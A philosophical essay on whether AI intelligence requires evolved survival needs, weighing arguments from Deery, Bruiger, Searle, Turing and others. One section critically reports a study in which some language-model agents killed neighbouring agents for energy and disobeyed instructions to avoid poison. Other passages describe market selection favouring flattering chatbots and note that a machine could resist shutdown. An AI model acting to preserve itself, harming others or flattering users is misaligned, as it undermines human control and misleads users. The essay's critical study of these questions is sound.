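The argument also depends on the premise that what shaped an ability is part of what the ability is. Suppose one person learned Portuguese as a child in Lisbon and another learned it at evening classes, and they now speak it equally well. Both can speak Portuguese, even though different processes shaped their abilities. Deery needs a reason to think that intelligence is different. His claim about measurement doesn't provide one, because a trait need not be measured by its evolved function.

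A more practical version of the argument would be that only the pressure to survive produces certain abilities, such as noticing an unexpected danger while busy with something else. Researchers could test this claim, but it would give no reason to deny intelligence to a machine that showed these abilities.

### Whose intelligence a tool has

Bruiger argues that things matter to an organism because it must maintain itself to stay alive. A cat continually rebuilds its own body, and it dies if its surroundings stop providing food and warmth. He calls a system that produces and maintains itself autopoietic. A treat works as a reward because the cat already wants food. In his view, a number labelled "reward" does not matter to a program because nothing is at stake for it. The program's goals are the programmer's, and Bruiger concludes that its intelligence is too, so a tool has only "derived intelligence".

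Bruiger therefore needs the premise that an ability belongs to whoever's goals it serves, which seems doubtful. A defence lawyer works for her client's goals, but if she finds a gap in the prosecution's case, the cleverness is hers. He could reply that the lawyer also has goals of her own and a program doesn't. But the client couldn't have found the gap, and the people who write the best chess programs couldn't find the programs' moves. Writing a program that finds good moves takes a different ability from finding them.

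According to The Next Web, Lee denies that AI is truly intelligent because it solves problems chosen by humans, and he compares its relation to us with the brain's relation to the genes. But he regards the brain as an agent that works for the genes and still counts animals with brains as intelligent, so by his own account a system can work for something else and be intelligent.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues more empirically that people do the hard part. They choose the training text, the network's structure, the task and the prompt's wording, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. He cites a study that compared a language model's medical diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt used when the model worked alone, and Roitblat concludes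 that the prompt writer supplied the extra intelligence.

This is a fair warning against giving a machine all the credit for a joint effort. But a child doesn't choose the structure of its brain, its first language or its school either, and we could describe everything it learns as changes in the connections between nerve cells. Roitblat also thinks that current models can't solve a problem that requires a new insight unless someone has already published the answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, are also sceptical, but they acknowledge reports that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They attribute this to the models quickly searching and recombining known techniques.

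Bruiger's *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018) places neural networks in an "ambiguous zone" between tools and agents, because no designer specifies the state they end up in. Observers can only theorise about what happens inside them, as with organisms. If nobody specified how a network does something, it is harder to say that the ability belongs to its designer.

### Whether anyone could build an artificial insect

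In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) claim that no machine could have even an insect's intelligence. They take their standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce.

To build such a robot, they argue, engineers need a mathematical model of how it will interact with its environment. They can write the model themselves or let a neural network form one during training. But natural environments are full of complex systems, such as weather, animals and people, which have three features that Landgrebe and Smith think defeat modelling:

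- The variables needed to describe them change, as when a child learns to swim and can suddenly do something new.
- They are non-ergodic, which means roughly that watching them for a long time doesn't reveal the odds of what will happen next.
- They behave differently in different contexts.

Data from such systems are therefore never representative, and a machine trained on them will sooner or later fail badly.

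The argument works only if intelligent behaviour requires a better model than anyone can make. But a housefly copes with wind and swatting hands, presumably without an accurate model of either. Landgrebe and Smith mention that flies can't adapt to window panes, so failure in some contexts can't be enough to rule out an insect's intelligence. They could reply that a fly is a complex system and adapts in ways that machines can't. That would need a separate argument, because the environment is as unpredictable for a fly as it is for a machine.

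Landgrebe and Smith considered it impossible for a machine to converse spontaneously, as people do, over a long period, and they used driving through San Francisco to illustrate what mathematics can't handle. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers there, and many people have long conversations with chatbots. Landgrebe and Smith did allow that machines can do well at parts of a problem, and a taxi that neither repairs itself nor reproduces doesn't meet Brooks's standard. But these successes count against the idea that traffic and conversation are too unpredictable for machines to cope with.

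They also argue that researchers couldn't evolve machine intelligence, because nobody knows how to model evolutionary pressure. But people can use a process without a model of it, as farmers did when they bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

### Turing, functionalism and the Chinese room

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges often mistake it for the person. The result doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, where it came from or whether it needs anything.

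Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a 2025 test in which judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human, the language model GPT-4.5 or a real person. They chose the model 73% of the time. However, the conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had told the model what kind of person to imitate. The result is good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but weak evidence about most other abilities.

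A more basic objection is that the right behaviour can come from the wrong process. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises it in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A program that looked up a stored reply to every possible conversation could pass Turing's test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Its table of replies, like the table of AIXI's actions, could never exist, because 30 symbols can form about 10^295 different texts of just 200 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example still shows that behaviour alone doesn't guarantee intelligence.

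Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in the organisation of a system, avoids this problem. Thirst, for instance, is a state that arises when an animal lacks water, makes it look for water, and combines with its memory of where the river is. Anything with the right organisation would have the same state, whether it consisted of nerve cells or computer chips and whether it evolved or came from a factory, but a giant look-up table would not, because it is organised differently.

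Bruiger objects that we have only our own models of how a brain is organised, so a machine built from such a model would not be a duplicate of the brain. This makes it harder to copy a particular person's mind. But functionalism requires only the organisation that matters for intelligence, not a perfect duplicate. Nobody has established which organisation that is, so we can't tell from functionalism alone whether current AI is intelligent.

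There is some evidence that models and people reach similar answers in different ways. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to be confident. A different method can still be intelligent, since people also multiply two numbers in several ways. But confidence without evidence is a weakness, and researchers can detect it with a wide enough range of tests, without looking inside the model.

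John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that a program can't understand anything merely by running. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that look as if a Chinese speaker wrote them, though he doesn't understand any Chinese. The main reply is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would then be running a second mind that he had no access to.

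Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding rather than survival. Needing food and fearing death wouldn't teach the man in the room Chinese, and an organism could presumably keep itself alive without understanding any language. Accepting Searle's argument therefore gives someone no particular reason to accept Deery's.

### The claim that AI already has general intelligence

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence:

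- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and they point out that few people reach the third.

They accept that models don't form independent goals as people do, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. They also deny that intelligence requires a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

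Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds these replies too quick. He suggests that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the oracle example assumes that he is wrong. But an oracle asked how to rescue a trapped miner would have to work out intermediate goals, such as getting air to him first, and it could do this without wanting anything for itself. So a general problem-solver probably needs to set intermediate goals, but not to have goals of its own.

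Conner also points out that Hawking had a body and plenty of autonomy. Hawking was diagnosed at 21, after growing up running, climbing and handling things. His case shows that a person can keep their intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anyone could develop it without a body.

Daniel Story notices a tension in the definition. The four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve movement. If surgery and carpentry are partly cognitive, a system that only produces text can't do some of the cognitive tasks that humans can. The researchers could reply that only the thinking part counts, but their conclusion would then depend on how they separated the thinking from the rest of the task.

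Maudlin thinks a machine's origin is relevant as evidence. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocery shop, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. If one apple-like object in 1,000 is wax and nobody can tell by looking, someone who picks one up should be 99.9% confident that it is real, but only 50% confident if half of them are wax. Similarly, developers trained language models to produce text like ours, so a humanlike answer is weaker evidence of a humanlike process when it comes from a model. This seems right, but it doesn't mean that a built machine can't be intelligent. Cutting the apple open would show whether it was real, regardless of where it came from.

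A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the four researchers slip from general intelligence to AGI, and says the bigger problem lies in the question itself. Kenny Easwaran makes a related point at Daily Nous. The four researchers set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, so they conclude only that if people have general intelligence, current models do too. Someone who accepts the disunity claim could agree with this and still deny that people or models have general intelligence.

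### An evolved crab and a built one

Imagine that explorers on a distant planet find metal crabs that evolved there by natural selection. The crabs collect sunlight, repair their own legs, breed, and learn to avoid new dangers. Engineers then build a crab that behaves exactly as an evolved one would in every situation, including when it is damaged or short of power.

| View | Is the built crab intelligent in the same sense? |
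|---|---|
| Turing's test, extended to all behaviour | Yes |
| Functionalism | Yes, if its insides have the relevant organisation |
| Maudlin | Its origin is a reason for doubt until someone examines how it works |
| Deery | No, unless copying an evolved crab counts as replicating what evolution provided |
| Bruiger in 2021 | Yes, if it is an artificial organism that maintains itself |
| Bruiger in 2018 | Probably not, because embodiment includes a history of natural selection |
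| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody could build it |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Landgrebe and Smith differ from everyone else about what engineers can build, and a functionalist and Maudlin would both want to know what is inside the crab. But suppose the engineers succeed, open up both crabs and find the same organisation. Deery and a functionalist would then agree about how the built crab would escape from a trap or deal with a new predator. They could still disagree about whether to call it intelligent in the same sense, but this would be a disagreement about a word, as with the swamp copy of Davidson.

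Whether some words apply to a thing depends on its history. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because the central bank didn't issue it. Other words depend on what the thing can do, so a perfect copy of a key is still a key because it opens the door. We mostly use "intelligent" to explain and predict what someone can do, which makes it more like "key". This is a good reason to leave evolutionary history out of the definition of intelligence, though it doesn't prove that including it is a mistake.

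Unlike the crab, today's chatbots don't repair or power themselves. Supporters and opponents of the survival view can agree on this, and on which problems chatbots solve, but still disagree about whether chatbots are intelligent. It would be clearer to say that a chatbot solves many kinds of problem and doesn't maintain itself. The choice of word can still matter, because someone who hears that a chatbot is intelligent may assume that it wants things.

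Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* goes further and describes intelligence as "a hominin-shaped heuristic", a quick way for people to perceive qualities they value in one another. On this view, searching for AGI is misguided. But a concept can reflect human interests and still apply to real features. Gardeners decide which plants count as weeds, but that decision doesn't change how fast the plants grow. Likewise, people may decide which abilities count as intelligence, but whether a machine has those abilities doesn't depend on their decision.

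### Language models that can starve

The claim that machines have no survival of their own to secure would look weaker if they had a drive to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such a drive in eight language models. Each model controlled one or more agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 when it reached a food source. An agent with more than enough energy could use 150 units to reproduce. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included the rule that an agent without energy would die, but no instruction to survive.

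In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could roughly double that. In another experiment, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north. The way was sometimes safe and sometimes led through poison that the prompt described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was in a game | Obeyed when the way was safe | Obeyed when there was poison |
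|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts", but the table gives only limited support for this. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The results also don't look like a single drive. An animal that would kill to stay alive would presumably also avoid poison, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour half the time and always walked into the poison. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually avoided the poison.

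There were probably only six trials of each kind, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, the sentence about a game reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five trials in six to one in six, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The drop in obedience is more convincing, because three models went from obeying in every trial to obeying in a third of them.

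But an agent might avoid poison to complete the user's task rather than from a wish to live, since it can't deliver the treasure if it dies on the way. Even the models that always obeyed advanced only about 7 squares on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 without it, possibly because the poison killed them before they arrived.

Reproduction is similarly hard to interpret. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. But the prompt listed reproduction as one of six possible actions, so an agent that chose at random would sometimes have reproduced too.

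Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned these patterns from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. A model trained on thousands of stories about starving people can continue another one. This would explain why one sentence about a game could change GPT-4o's behaviour so much, since people write differently about games. Masumori and Ikegami take the change as a sign that the attacks without that sentence reflected a real instinct. But when one of its agents died, GPT-4o itself kept running unchanged on the company's computers, and it needed none of the energy on the grid.

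But imitation doesn't rule out a real goal. Children learn many of their goals by copying other people, and a copied goal can guide someone for life. Better evidence that a model has its own goals would be behaviour that stayed the same when researchers changed the wording, described death in unfamiliar terms, or trained a model on text with talk of survival removed. Researchers would also need to test situations where staying alive didn't help with the user's task. Even a stable goal would not satisfy Bruiger unless the system depended on its surroundings to exist. But a machine could resist being switched off, and cause real trouble by doing so, without meeting his condition.

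### Training and markets in place of natural selection

*The Selfish Machine* describes a 2019 argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that there is no reason to expect AI to develop humanlike drives for dominance, because it won't be a product of natural selection. Deery uses the same difference between AI and humans to argue that AI lacks our kind of intelligence. Both arguments would be weaker if another process had the same effects on AI as natural selection.

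Training is one candidate. As training adjusts a language model's parameters to improve its predictions, the model gains abilities that nobody wrote into it. Training resembles evolution in this respect, but it usually improves one model instead of sorting through a population, and it rewards correct predictions rather than survival. Later training may reward answers that people like, but developers still choose that standard.

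Markets come closer to natural selection. AI models differ, companies base new models on successful old ones, and unpopular models disappear. Suppose that half of all chatbot designs flatter their users, and that companies carry 90% of these into the next generation but only 60% of the others. The share of designs that flatter rises from 50% to 60% after one generation and to 88% after five, even if no developer wanted flattery. Flattery could then have a function on the account that Millikan and Neander defend, since it would exist because it helped earlier models succeed.

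The selection of AI models is more like the domestication of crops than evolution in the wild. Farmers selected maize for large cobs that hold on to their seeds, and it has been very successful even though it now depends on people to plant it. Markets similarly favour models that please customers, while companies provide the electricity and repairs. Training and markets may therefore shape machines much as evolution shapes organisms, but they don't shape them mainly around survival needs.

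That could change if users' attachment regularly saved models from replacement and companies built new models from the ones that survived. Selection would then favour whatever made users attached. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it for paying users within days, after many people complained. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to achieve this.

### Strange intelligence and the single scale

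Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept much of what critics say about how AI differs from animals. They agree that its architecture is unlike a brain's, that evolution did not shape it, and that its makers impose its goals. They still consider it intelligent, and conclude that it is the strangest intelligence we have met so far. Their definition of intelligence covers goals of any kind, no matter who sets them.

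They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but both animals find food, move around and mate. An AI might write a better essay than most students and then make a mistake no child would.

An image-recognition program may misidentify a picture after a change too slight for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics often take such errors as proof that the program never understood anything, but people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that we lack general intelligence. Likewise, we can infer much less from a machine's high IQ score than from a person's, because abilities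 that go together in people may not go together in machines.

They extend this reasoning to survival. A server hosting a language model would fail at everything in a desert without electricity, much like their human in the deep sea. Defenders of the survival view can reply that people at least try to reach the surface. This is a real difference, but it concerns having one's own goals more than the ability to solve problems.

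If AI is strange in this sense, the problem of choosing weights will often prevent a single scale from ranking people and machines. Suppose we compare two systems on ten unrelated abilities, and each is equally likely to be better at any one of them. The chance that one of the two is better at all ten is

2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512

In the other 511 cases, the ranking depends on the weights. A single score works better within a group of similar test-takers, whose abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly, and the positive manifold counts against this, but their argument about machines doesn't depend on his view. Scores on different tests could correlate strongly among people, and also among language models, even if the typical person and the typical model had quite different strengths.

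They also doubt that AI will be like us before it surpasses us. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as a sign that superhuman ones are coming may be caught off guard. A machine could overtake people at most tasks long before it removed its last few weaknesses and outdid them at every task. There might be no agreed point at which it had been their equal.
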